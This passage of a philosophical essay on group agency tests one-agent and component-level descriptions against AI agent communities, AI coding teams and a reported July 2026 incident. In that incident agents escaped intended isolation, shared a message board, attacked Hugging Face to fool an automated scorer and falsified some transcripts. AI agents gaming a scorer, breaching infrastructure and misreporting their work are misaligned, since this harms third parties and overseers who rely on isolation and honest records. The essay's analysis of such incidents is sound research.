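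The example has two weaknesses. First, the same two members also reject the statement "if emissions cause warming, the party should support the policies", so honest votes would have defeated the policies anyway. Moen acknowledges this and replies that members may not know how the others will vote. Second, in standard logic, an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, so nobody can consistently reject both the claim that emissions cause warming and the "if" statement about the policies.

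A small change to the hiring example avoids both problems. Suppose the department adds a third requirement, that it has money for the post, and all three members know from the budget that it does. Honest votes would still produce an offer, since each requirement has majority support. But if Bill and Carol vote against all three requirements to be safe, the committee records that there is no money.

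The one-agent and component-level descriptions lead to different predictions. An observer who treats the committee as one well-informed agent expects it to record that there is money and, after reading the minutes, expects it not to interview anyone else. An observer who knows Bill and Carol expects them to conclude next month that the department can afford a candidate they like.

The one-agent description could be repaired by treating the committee as an agent that dislikes this candidate and makes excuses. Moen imagines a woman called Linda who denies that emissions cause warming because she wants to go on consuming as before. He argues that she differs from the party because she has no smaller agents inside her casting votes. He may be right, but people can predict Linda's excuses without looking inside her, and they could do the same with the committee. The repaired description would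 predict well while Bill and Carol held the majority, but it would fail when Bill went on leave and someone who agreed with Amy took his place.

In another of Moen's examples, nobody misreports anything. Adapted to the department, the example has one group of experts decide whether the candidate can teach and another decide whether she can do research. The teaching experts think she teaches well but is a bad researcher, and the research experts think the reverse. Each group's opinion counts only on its own subject, so the department hires her, although every member thinks it shouldn't. Moen treats this as the department going against its well-informed members. But if each group is right about its own subject, the department has reached a true conclusion that all its members missed. An observer who judged the candidate on the evidence would have predicted the offer, so this example seems to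 support List and Pettit.

List and Pettit were aware of strategic voting, and wrote that a group agent has to be organised so that honesty serves its members' interests. The premise-based procedure achieves this when members care most about the premises. List and Pettit suggested encouraging this attitude by giving people esteem for voting honestly, but admitted that this is hard to do. Moen replies that an account of group agency that works only for such well-behaved members is an idealisation, whereas the intentional stance is supposed to work in the real world.

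His examples are all invented, so they don't show how often real committees behave this way. A theorem shows that people can manipulate any voting procedure with three or more possible outcomes, unless it is a dictatorship. There is therefore almost always some situation in which a member would gain by misreporting, but members may not recognise that situation or may be unwilling to lie.

### Whether individual minds are enough

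A stronger objection to group minds applies even if everyone votes honestly. Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, considers the claim that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system. Suppose someone cites this intention to explain why Sally received a job offer. Members of a hiring committee voted for her, people in human resources talked to one another, and someone sent the letter. These people's thoughts and actions, along with the documents they used, seem to explain everything, so adding an intention of Microsoft's own is unnecessary.

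The sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" may still be true. Rupert compares it to the statement that the average American family has 3.14 members, which was true in 2000 even though no family had 3.14 members. Similarly, facts about individual employees could make the sentence about Microsoft true.

The psychologists Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis object that the same reasoning would rule out individual minds, because neurons can in principle explain everything a person does. Rupert replies that people have first-person evidence that they think. He also argues that explaining a thought by neurons means moving from psychology to biology, which can't easily express some psychological patterns. Explaining Microsoft's intention by its employees' intentions, by contrast, stays within psychology, so a separate company intention is redundant.

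The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker asked whether groups might also show patterns of their own. Rupert discusses a possible example, in which animals spread out between feeding sites in proportion to the food. If one site has 80 per cent of the food, about 80 per cent of the animals go there, as if the group had worked out how to use the food efficiently. But a single great tit already divides its visits between sites in this proportion, so the pattern in a group of a hundred is just the sum of what each bird does.

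A committee is a harder case for Rupert than the birds, because its hiring decision depends on the voting rule as well as the members' opinions. Rupert could reply that individuals invented the rule and follow it, so the explanation still mentions only individual minds.

Rupert's principle of simplicity also differs from minimum description length. He wants to avoid positing more minds than the explanation requires. Minimum description length counts bits, and a sentence about Microsoft can be far shorter than a description of its thousands of employees. Rupert and his opponents can therefore both claim to have the simpler account.

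### Pettit's case against fictions

Pettit maintains that group agents aren't fictions. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Thomas Hobbes, that a group speaks only through a person or body that represents it, and that when that body is an assembly, the majority speaks for everyone. The discursive dilemma is a problem for this view because majority votes on connected questions may contradict each other. A group that has to speak consistently therefore can't simply adopt the majority's view on each question.

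In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, Pettit adds that the groups we recognise as agents can make contracts and commitments, as people can, and that we can establish their agency only by evidence of how they deal with others. This suggests using contracts to test the two kinds of description. A supplier who signs a contract with a company expects to be paid even if every manager leaves before the bill is due. The one-agent description can support that prediction, but a model of the present managers' wishes can't. To support it, a description of the parts would have to include the company's records, its rules for paying bills and the courts.

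Moen accepts that treating a group as an agent can be convenient. International-relations scholars, for instance, often model a country as wanting to cut its defence spending if it believes a rival will do the same, but they usually don't think the country is literally an agent. Moen thinks such models remain fictions as long as individuals' beliefs and aims can explain what the group does.

### Two committees with the same members

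Philosophers who agree that some groups are agents still disagree about what makes them agents. Interpretivists, including Tollefsen, List and Pettit, hold that a group has beliefs and desires if an ideal observer who knew all its behaviour could successfully predict what it does by ascribing them. Functionalists require the group to have internal states with the right causes and effects. For example, a person's belief that it is raining might be whatever internal state is caused by signs of rain and leads them to take an umbrella if they want to stay dry.

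Critics have long worried that too many things count as agents under interpretivism. *Two theories of group agency* (Strohmaier 2019) notes that one could roughly predict humanity's behaviour by supposing that it intends to warm the planet. List and Pettit can exclude this case because they require an agent to be reasonably rational, and humanity also closes coal plants, which conflicts with the supposed intention. Tollefsen adds that an agent must use language that others can interpret.

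Strohmaier then constructs a case that passes both tests. A philosophy department draws five names from an urn to form its teaching committee, puts them back, and by chance draws the same five for its public engagement committee. There are still two committees, with different duties, but whatever one does in the outside world, the other seems to do as well.

Suppose the five meet as the teaching committee and decide to hide alarm clocks around the department as a prank. Only the teaching committee intended this, but an observer who sees five people hiding clocks can't tell whether it or the public engagement committee is responsible. Interpretivists could reply that the two committees would answer differently if someone questioned them, and that such dispositions count as behaviour.

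Strohmaier changes the story to block this answer. Each committee can now dissolve itself or the other merely by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that a coin toss will settle their intentions. If the coin lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to dissolve the other. It lands heads, and both dissolve at once. Nobody can question a committee that no longer exists, and before the toss neither committee could have said what it would intend. But the former members know how the coin landed, so Strohmaier concludes that the committees had definite intentions that interpretivism can't identify.

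The argument depends on what counts as the group's behaviour and what counts as its inner workings. Strohmaier counts conversation among members as internal, like activity in a brain. Interpretivists could count it as behaviour, but he objects that they would then hardly differ from functionalists. They could also say that there is no fact about which committee intended what, as Dennett did about some of Ella's beliefs. Strohmaier rejects this because the members were there and have no doubt. Their testimony establishes how the coin landed and what someone had announced, but not whether that amounts to two different intentions, which is the point in dispute. The example therefore seems less decisive than he suggests.

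### What better predictions could settle

Moen's disagreement with List and Pettit is the easiest to test. Researchers could ask committee members privately what they believe about each premise, then compare their answers with their votes. They could also give some members a stake in the conclusion without changing the evidence for the premises, for example by paying them if the proposal fails. If the committee is a single agent that follows the evidence, its stated view of the premises shouldn't change, but if Moen is right, it should change when enough of the paid members have votes that can affect the result.

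The size of the effect would show how much a forecaster could gain by modelling the members. Suppose a committee denies an obvious truth in 1 per cent of its votes. A forecaster who knows this rate, but not which votes will be denials, has an average log loss of about 0.08 bits per vote, so even a perfect model of the members could reduce the loss by no more than that. If the rate is 20 per cent, the loss is 0.72 bits, and studying the members may well be worthwhile.

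Better predictions could settle only part of the dispute with Rupert. He regards whether groups have minds as an empirical question, and would have to reconsider if a group's state explained something that its members' states couldn't. But a one-agent description might predict better only because the forecaster knows little about the members, as is usual for outsiders. Rupert could accept that result and still deny that the group has a mind.

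Social scientists' success in predicting firms raises the same difficulty. List argues that our best theories of firms treat them as having beliefs and desires, and that we should normally believe in the things our best theories describe. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, replies that a firm's "beliefs" may not be the same kind of thing as a person's, just as "jade" names two different minerals. Cognitive scientists could investigate how similar the two kinds of belief are, but they couldn't learn this from accurate price forecasts.

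Strohmaier designed his coin case so that the committees behave identically whichever way the coin lands. Predicting their behaviour therefore cannot settle the dispute over the case, which is about what it means to have an intention.

Pettit's argument may also have a purpose other than prediction. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, distinguishes the claim that observers need group minds to explain events from the claim that members need to keep their group consistent to achieve its aims. A party member who asks what the party must say about spending, given what it has said about taxes, is helping to decide the party's behaviour rather than forecasting it. She may have good reason to think of the party as one agent even if a political scientist could predict its vote better by studying the members.

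## Communities of language models that exchange opinions

Researchers can repeat the same discussion among AI agents a hundred times, changing one relationship between members each time, which is impossible with a human committee. *Physics of Agents* reports on more than 10,000 simulated communities of language models. A formula with 19 adjustable numbers predicts much of what happened in them, without assigning the community a goal or running a language model.

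### Thirty-two agents and eight rounds

A typical community had 32 agents, all running on the same small model (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma, Qwen or Llama). Each community discussed one question with two possible answers. Forty questions were competition maths problems, and 20 were political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". For the political statements, each agent played a person with a profile taken from survey data. For the maths problems, each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem, which gave the agents different expertise. The researchers kept only questions on which the agents' first answers varied a lot, so these communities probably changed their answers more than most would.

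In each round, every agent gave a gut answer and wrote a two-sentence message defending it. A fixed network determined which agents received the message. Each tie was either friendly or unfriendly, which determined whether the receiving agent saw the message listed under sources it tended to agree with or sources it tended to disagree with. All the agents then answered again at the same time.

Most communities started with weak opinions and ended with stronger ones, increasingly on the same side. On maths problems, majorities moved from the incorrect answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. Political opinions drifted to the right in three of the four models. For example, the share of Gemma communities leaning right rose from 75 to 96 per cent.

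### One update for three agents

The formula gives the probability that an agent will hold opinion +1 (say, "agree") in the next round, as opposed to −1. It first adds up the influences on the agent:

*h* = *g* + β<sup>+</sup>*F* − β<sup>−</sup>*U* + β<sub>0</sub>(*F* + *U*).

Here *F* is the sum of the friendly neighbours' current opinions and *U* is the sum of the unfriendly neighbours' opinions. The agent's own leaning, *g*, depends on its persona and the question. β<sub>0</sub> measures the pull of any neighbour, friendly or unfriendly, β<sup>+</sup> the extra pull of a friendly one, and β<sup>−</sup> the push of an unfriendly one. The agent chooses +1 with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*h*</sup>), so an agent with *h* = 0 is equally likely to choose either side.

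For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the fitted values are β<sup>+</sup> = 2.39, β<sup>−</sup> = 1.08 and β<sub>0</sub> = 0.61. A friendly neighbour's opinion therefore has a weight of 3.00 (2.39 + 0.61), and an unfriendly neighbour's has a weight of −0.47 (0.61 − 1.08). A tie is attractive if its weight is positive, meaning the agent tends to move to its neighbour's side, and repulsive if its weight is negative.

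Suppose agent A has a friendly tie with B and an unfriendly tie with C, and B and C don't communicate. A currently agrees with a statement, and B and C disagree with it. A's persona leans slightly towards agreeing (*g* = 0.5), and B and C have no leaning.

| Agent | Opinion now | *h* | Chance of agreeing next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | agree | 0.5 − 3.00 + 0.47 = −2.03 | 12% |
| B | disagree | 3.00 | 95% |
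| C | disagree | −0.47 | 38% |

The most likely result, with a probability of 52 per cent, is that A and B swap sides and C stays where it is.

"Social temperature" is the amount of randomness in these updates, and is separate from the language models' own temperature setting. To vary it, the researchers divided *h* by a number *T*, with *T* = 1 for the rule as fitted. At *T* = 10, B's chance of joining A falls from 95 to 57 per cent. At high temperatures, the average opinion in a simulated community stays near zero, and at low temperatures the community settles into one fixed arrangement. The strength of the average opinion fluctuates most at a critical temperature between the two. The fitted rule was below this temperature for all four models and both kinds of question, which would explain why weak opinions didn't last. The researchers varied the randomness only in the formula, so they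 haven't shown that real communities of agents would behave this way if their answers became more random.

The tie weights help to explain why communities tended towards consensus rather than splitting into two hostile camps. Friendly neighbours had weights between 0.99 and 3.03. Unfriendly neighbours had a negative weight in only two of the eight fits, and in one of those it was −0.01. In the other six, agents moved slightly towards their unfriendly neighbours too.

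### How well the rule predicts

The researchers fitted the rule to half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Agents rarely change their minds, so a forecaster can be right most of the time by predicting that nobody will. *Physics of Agents* therefore uses a balanced score, which gives equal weight to agents that switch and agents that stay, and equal weight to the two answers. A forecaster who always predicts no change between rounds scores 50. The table gives the range of scores across the four models and two kinds of question, on random networks not used for fitting.

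| What the forecast uses | Score for the next round | Score for eight rounds from the first opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's latest known opinion | 50 | 53–65 |
| Persona and question | 45–60 | 45–60 |
| The same, plus the community's average opinion | 54–73 | 56–68 |
| Persona, question and network, with one strength for all ties | 50–76 | 48–67 |
| The full rule | 75–86 | 61–77 |

The paper's abstract describes the rule as predicting from initial opinions alone, but the rule also needs the network, the personas and the question.

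The researchers also tested the rule for GPT-4o-mini on kinds of network that had not been used to derive it, including square and triangular grids on which all ties were friendly. It scored between 85 and 98 for the next round and between 60 and 89 over eight rounds. This is the paper's best evidence for modelling the ties, since a description that only captured how one kind of network behaves should have done worse.

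The full rule's advantage is much less reliable over eight rounds. On the balanced score, it beat the forecast from the community's average by 0.3 points or less in two of the eight comparisons. On plain accuracy, at least one simpler forecast beat it in six of the eight, though a variant in which agents update at random times did better for Llama. In a larger community of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full rule predicted the next round on maths problems better than the forecast from the average did (80 against 75), but the forecast from the average was better over eight rounds (71 against 67). Small errors about individual agents probably accumulate when the rule works from its own predictions. Itkin's simple two-state model similarly outperformed a model that tracked neighbours.

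The researchers ran each community four times with the same personas, network and question, and the runs often ended differently. Even a perfect model would therefore sometimes be wrong about a single community, so they also compared the overall mix of outcomes, which the rule reproduced fairly well.

### A community that seems to want something

The full rule is a component-level description with very simple parts. It treats each agent as a device that turns its neighbours' opinions into a probability, and it ignores the content of the messages. The forecast from the community's average is closer to an aggregate description, because it replaces all the ties with a single number. Both predict better than chance without assigning the community a goal, so predictable behaviour alone is not evidence that a group is an agent.

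None of the forecasts in the paper treated the community as one agent, so we don't know whether such a description would have done better or worse. The researchers' mathematics starts from a quantity they call energy, or social pressure, which is low when friends agree, opponents disagree and agents hold opinions that suit their personas. One could therefore describe the community as a single agent that wants to make this pressure as low as possible.

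In the three-agent example, pressure is lowest when A and B agree with the statement and C disagrees. A single agent choosing all three opinions would pick that arrangement, but the update rule gives it a probability of only 7 per cent. A and B will probably swap sides instead, and may keep swapping, because each responds to the other's previous opinion. If they took turns, one would probably join the other and the pressure would fall. We could then predict the group's behaviour fairly well by saying that it wants to lower the pressure. But physicists developed this kind of equation for magnets, whose atoms also tend to settle into low-energy arrangements, and they can explain that behaviour without assuming that magnets have wants.

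A more interesting one-agent description is that a community discussing a maths problem wants the right answer. A forecaster could use the approach of Orseau and colleagues and predict that the final majority will be right with probability 1 − ε, estimating ε from the training questions. The rival forecaster would run the update rule many times and count how often each side won. Both would forecast only the final majority, because the one-agent description doesn't specify which members hold which opinion. Both should also know the correct answer, and the forecaster with the lower log loss on new questions would win.

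The existing data are a problem for the truth-seeking description. Each of the two answer positions was correct for half of the maths problems, but the share of Llama's answers in one position fell from 39 to 16 per cent during the discussions, so at most 66 per cent of its final answers can have been right. A preference for the other position might predict Llama's answers better than a desire for the truth.

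The update rule can also explain truth-seeking without a shared goal. When the researchers fitted separate weights for right and wrong neighbours, all four models gave more weight to friendly neighbours who were right. For GPT-4o-mini, the weights were 3.22 for right friendly neighbours and 2.91 for wrong ones. That small difference, repeated across many ties and rounds, could move a community towards the truth. It may arise because right answers come with better arguments.

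Rewiring the network would distinguish the descriptions more clearly. An agent with a fixed goal and the same information should reach the same answer however its parts are connected. In one example from the paper, a community kept its original majority in all four runs on a random network and switched sides in all four on a square grid. The researchers chose this example and say such cases are uncommon, so a proper test would rewire many communities chosen in advance. They suggest that future work change ties, messages or first opinions. In their experiments, who hears whom stays fixed during a run, unlike on the message board that about 1,200 AI agents shared in July 2026.

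### Nine agents and a missed diagnosis

The agents in those communities had no joint task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents a joint task and compared a team with a single agent running on the same model. This comparison tests a natural one-agent description, that nine copies of Claude will behave like one copy.

In the main task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so a program within budget could treat only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between staying within budget and saving more lives. In a second task, they built a news recommender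 and had to balance gaining page views against limiting misinformation.

Each team had a project manager, who divided the work, and eight coders, who each wrote one piece. The table shows how many percentage points worse the teams did than a single agent. The measure for sepsis is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
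|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

For the sepsis program, predicting that the team will act like one copy of the model works well for Sonnet 4.6 but very poorly for Mythos Preview. For the recommender, the same prediction works best for Mythos Preview. Testing single agents could not have revealed these differences.

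Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these things less often than a single agent, even though each team had nine agents that could do them.

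Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84 per cent of it. For the recommender, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12.4 points to 10.4, a 16 per cent reduction that could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis gap but not of the recommender gap.

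Even the 84 per cent is not a causal estimate, because the researchers randomly assigned runs to teams or single agents but didn't assign which runs would test the program. The model that read the transcripts had to support every finding with a quotation, but it also had access to each program's final score, which may have affected what it recorded.

### Parts, relations or the whole

The team and the single agent ran on the same model, so the model alone can't explain the gap. More communication didn't reliably close it. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but agents' reviews of one another's code were unreliable even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

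Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit anyone's files, worked better. With Mythos Preview, such teams caught 79 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams, and also more than the single agent. The most reliable remedy combined this role with a safety document written by the manager. The three behaviours explain only 6 per cent of the document's effect, so it seems to have worked differently, by making the coders more cautious.

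These results seem to depend mainly on the relations among the agents, especially who is responsible for what and who may change whose work. The individual agents matter too, because a coder with one module has different instructions from a coder with the whole program. However, the model, the type of team and the three behaviours together account for only 36 per cent of the variation in sepsis scores between runs.

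One could instead describe the team as a single agent that cares more about money and less about patients. That fits the ordinary teams' scores and might explain why a team left a known fault alone. It is less plausible when no agent ran the program, so none knew that patients were being missed. It also implies that the whole team's values changed when one of its nine members got a new role. A description of the roles predicts the effect of that new role more directly.

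Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary differently in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, arguing that when a coding team's planner, executor and reviewer all serve one goal, the whole team is the smallest unit of independent action. By that standard, the sepsis team is one unit. The standard may be useful for deciding what to call a society, which is their purpose, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. The nine agents shared a task and an underlying model but didn't act as a single agent with that model would.

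### The expectation of group agents

Some researchers think AI collectives could become agents in a stronger sense. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss four possible routes from AI at roughly the level of a typical person to AI that outperforms large organisations of experts. For one route, they draw on List and Pettit to suggest that AI agents could form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, which may have beliefs and motives distinct from their members'. They call this route plausible but give no probability.

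Genewein and colleagues argue that specialised agents need to coordinate, and that AI agents can exchange far more information than people can and may even be copies of one another. These are good reasons to expect capable groups, but weaker reasons to expect groups with goals of their own. They also describe markets of AI agents that could solve problems through prices, and a market can allocate goods well without having goals of its own. *Aligning AI Teams* also shows that copies of one model can coordinate badly on something as basic as checking their joint work.

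Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the report, helped to devise the calculation for the moving triangle, and a similar comparison could test this forecast. Suppose an automated company has agents for pricing, advertising and purchasing, each told to maximise its own department's profit. An observer suspects that the company as a whole is pursuing market share. The observer should write that goal down before seeing the test data, use it to forecast the company's decisions, and compare the results with forecasts from a model of the departments and an aggregate model of the company's sales.

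Interventions would make the test harder to pass by luck. If the experimenters blocked price cuts, a company that wanted market share should find another way to get it, perhaps by advertising at a loss, even though this would violate the advertising agent's instructions. If they replaced the pricing agent with one running on a different model, the company should keep pursuing market share. The evidence for a group goal would be strong if the one-agent description kept predicting the effects of such interventions better than a good model of the departments and the messages between them. If the company won market share only because each department was following its own instructions, the forecast would still lack support, even if the company became very large or clever.

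## About 1,200 AI agents on a shared message board

In July 2026, AI agents communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Journalists soon called the agents a swarm, a hive mind and a government. The agents left records of their messages and reasoning, so we can check how far the evidence supports describing them as one agent.

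Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying these records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in about five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Each agent had its own task, many of which were impossible. The agents with impossible tasks still sought a pass from an automated scorer. Most of the agents' joint projects, including the attack, were attempts to learn how the scorer worked or to fool it.

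### Three accounts of the group

One could describe the agents as individuals that each wanted to pass and shared information because other agents' discoveries might help them. One could also describe them as an organisation with roles, promises and rules, or as a single agent that wanted to beat the scorer and acted through all 1,200. These descriptions lead to different predictions.

| | Individuals seeking their own scores | An organisation with roles | One agent with one goal |
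|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent | Agents ignore any request that doesn't help them | Members object and argue, and some break rules or leave | None, apart from random errors |
| Loss of a coordinator | Little changes | Work slows until a successor takes over | The other agents carry on with the same plan |
| An agent's score conflicts with the group's gain | The agent protects its score | The agent hesitates, and others try to persuade it | The agent gives up its score without persuasion |

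Anyone who writes down these predictions now already knows what happened, so a good match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

### Refusals and vetoes

Of 533 agents that were using the board before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. As with the robots that erred separately, that figure alone is as consistent with one agent whose parts sometimes err as with separate individuals.

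The agents that stayed out gave reasons, though, and random slips would not explain that. One called the attack malicious and decided to avoid it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that read the board, judged the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part.

Agents also developed rules for shared work, using words such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or object. Another agent, which was probably taking part in the attack, vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

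This exchange could be read as one mind reconsidering a plan, but other exchanges could not. One agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. A different agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead. Another found that something had changed its files despite its HOLD, and suspected that whatever had done it was reckless or malicious.

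On July 13, some agents signed their messages cryptographically because they worried that other agents would impersonate them. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A single agent using an open channel might also want this protection, but only against outsiders.

The individual account does not easily explain why agents waited when a HOLD cost them time. During the attack, for example, agents reasoned that they should respect a coordinator's request to wait. The organisation account fits both obedience and disobedience, since an organisation can have members who do either, but this also makes it the easiest account to fit after the event. A stricter test would require estimating how often agents obeyed a HOLD and predicting which ones would, and Wijk and colleagues don't report that rate.

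### When coordinators stopped

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a larger computing budget introduced itself, and PHASEONE10841 gave the newcomer its notes. The successor then organised several projects. While active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board, and agents that received them often delegated further. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment from the successor, directly or through other agents.

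Agents other than the successor coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the successor seemed to lose interest when the attack didn't help its own plans.

Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. By then, all eleven agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply. We would expect this of an organisation that had lost its leaders, but activity may also have fallen because many ordinary agents stopped too, or because the attack had not produced the information the agents wanted. To isolate the effect of losing coordinators, an experimenter would have to stop only the coordinators in one run and the same number of randomly chosen agents in another.

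Some practices outlasted the agents that began them. Message signing started after the main attack coordinators had gone, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted it. A new coordinator was active on July 13. This fits an organisation with records and successors better than individuals who each look after themselves, although a single agent would also show continuity.

A group's behaviour can persist without an organisation. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt one of its systems, which erased an earlier message board as a side effect. Within days, new agents built another. They had not received plans through the old board's messages, so the simplest explanation is that similar agents in a similar situation did the same thing again.

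### An agent's score and the group's gain

The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
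| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

These motives look mostly self-interested, but information about the scorer would have helped nearly everyone. When each member's interest coincides with the group's, the same act fits all three accounts, so cases where the two interests conflict are more useful for distinguishing the accounts.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had seen an answer illegitimately and expected the scorer to fail them. One agent that had seen an answer still had a very large budget and worried about losing its chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it reasoned that sacrifice was rational because its utility might already be near zero.

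An agent needs very little concern for others to reach that conclusion. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of passing and would lose that chance by running an experiment whose result would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. The others would gain one expected pass in total, and the agent would lose a fiftieth of one. It should run the experiment if it values another agent's pass at more than a fiftieth of its own.

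Other agents hesitated too. KAM1196A promised to run an experiment and reasoned, "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds. KAM1196A decided to go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because the danger to its own task seemed too great.

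One agent with one goal would not need recruiters, promises or pressure. Purely self-interested agents would not have volunteered for some of the experiments, because the results came only after the volunteer had finished and could no longer use them. Agents also shared many discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators did not notice agents free-riding on others' work.

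Training may explain this mixture. OpenAI trains models to delegate work and communicate on shared tasks, and believes this habit carried over to settings where OpenAI had not allowed communication. If so, the agents mostly pursued their own scores but were also inclined to help and follow other agents. Describing the group as an organisation of such agents fits the refusals, handovers and bargaining better than the other two accounts do.

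The agents often used "we" to mean a single agent, as when one weighed "our chance" of passing against what the "team" would learn, so their frequent use of the word is not evidence of a group mind.

### Copies of two models

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the identical robots, this makes the component-level description much shorter, because it has to cover only two models, plus each agent's task and budget, and the messages it had read.

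Copies of a model can agree without forming one mind. Many of these agents had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so trying to fool the scorer did not raise their scores. Similar models had read the same paper, which is enough to explain the shared mistake without assuming a group belief.

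Copies can also invent the same custom twice. On July 9 an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. That version spread, and the investigators found an agent that explicitly copied it. So a custom that appears in many places may have spread through messages, or several agents may have thought of it separately.

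The agents on the board also shared a problem, since most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small and unusual selection, and that selection explains some of their agreement.

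Similarity alone doesn't explain when the agents joined the attack. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed a breakthrough, but they had been just as similar the day before. To predict the timing, we also need to know who told whom what.

The essay *Liquid Intelligence* proposes a one-agent description instead. It argues that developers train models to produce useful text, not to be particular agents, so a model may never learn a firm boundary between itself and others. The model may then treat another agent's text as part of its own work, and the collective would be "one fragmentary agent". The essay rejects the idea that copies cooperate because each expects the others to choose as it does. But its evidence is inconsistent. It first says that models do not cooperate more with copies of themselves, and then that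 knowing they face a copy strongly increases cooperation.

A weak boundary could explain why some agents took on others' projects so readily. It explains less well why agents refused requests, feared impostors and weighed their own chances against the team's. An experimenter could test the idea by sending an agent the same request from a copy of itself, from a different model and from a person, and comparing how often it complies.

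### What the investigators could not test

Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They couldn't rerun the group without a coordinator, block the vetoes or change who appeared to have sent a message. Interventions like these distinguished between the two descriptions of the actor and the critic. Without them, all the evidence about the group comes from one uncontrolled sequence of events.

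OpenAI later built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This suggests that an agent's set-up strongly affects its behavior, but we can't tell from it how the agents would behave as a group.

The evidence has other limits. The transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and the study stops at July 13. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, and a few of the agents they studied ran on the same model. The investigators warned that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

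The investigators themselves attributed too much to the group when they first took "PHASEONE" to be a phase in one of its large projects. On their third visit, with many more transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name.

The existing records would still allow a better comparison. Forecasters could study the records from the first three days, then estimate the probability that particular agents would obey particular requests on the last two. The account with the lowest log loss would predict best, and this test would not require the main model. To test interventions, researchers could put copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in a closed simulation with harmless tasks, though those copies might behave differently from the research model.

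### Seeing one mind in a crowd

People readily see intentions. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. One student described it almost entirely in geometric terms, while nearly all the others described living characters, usually people, who fought, chased and hid.

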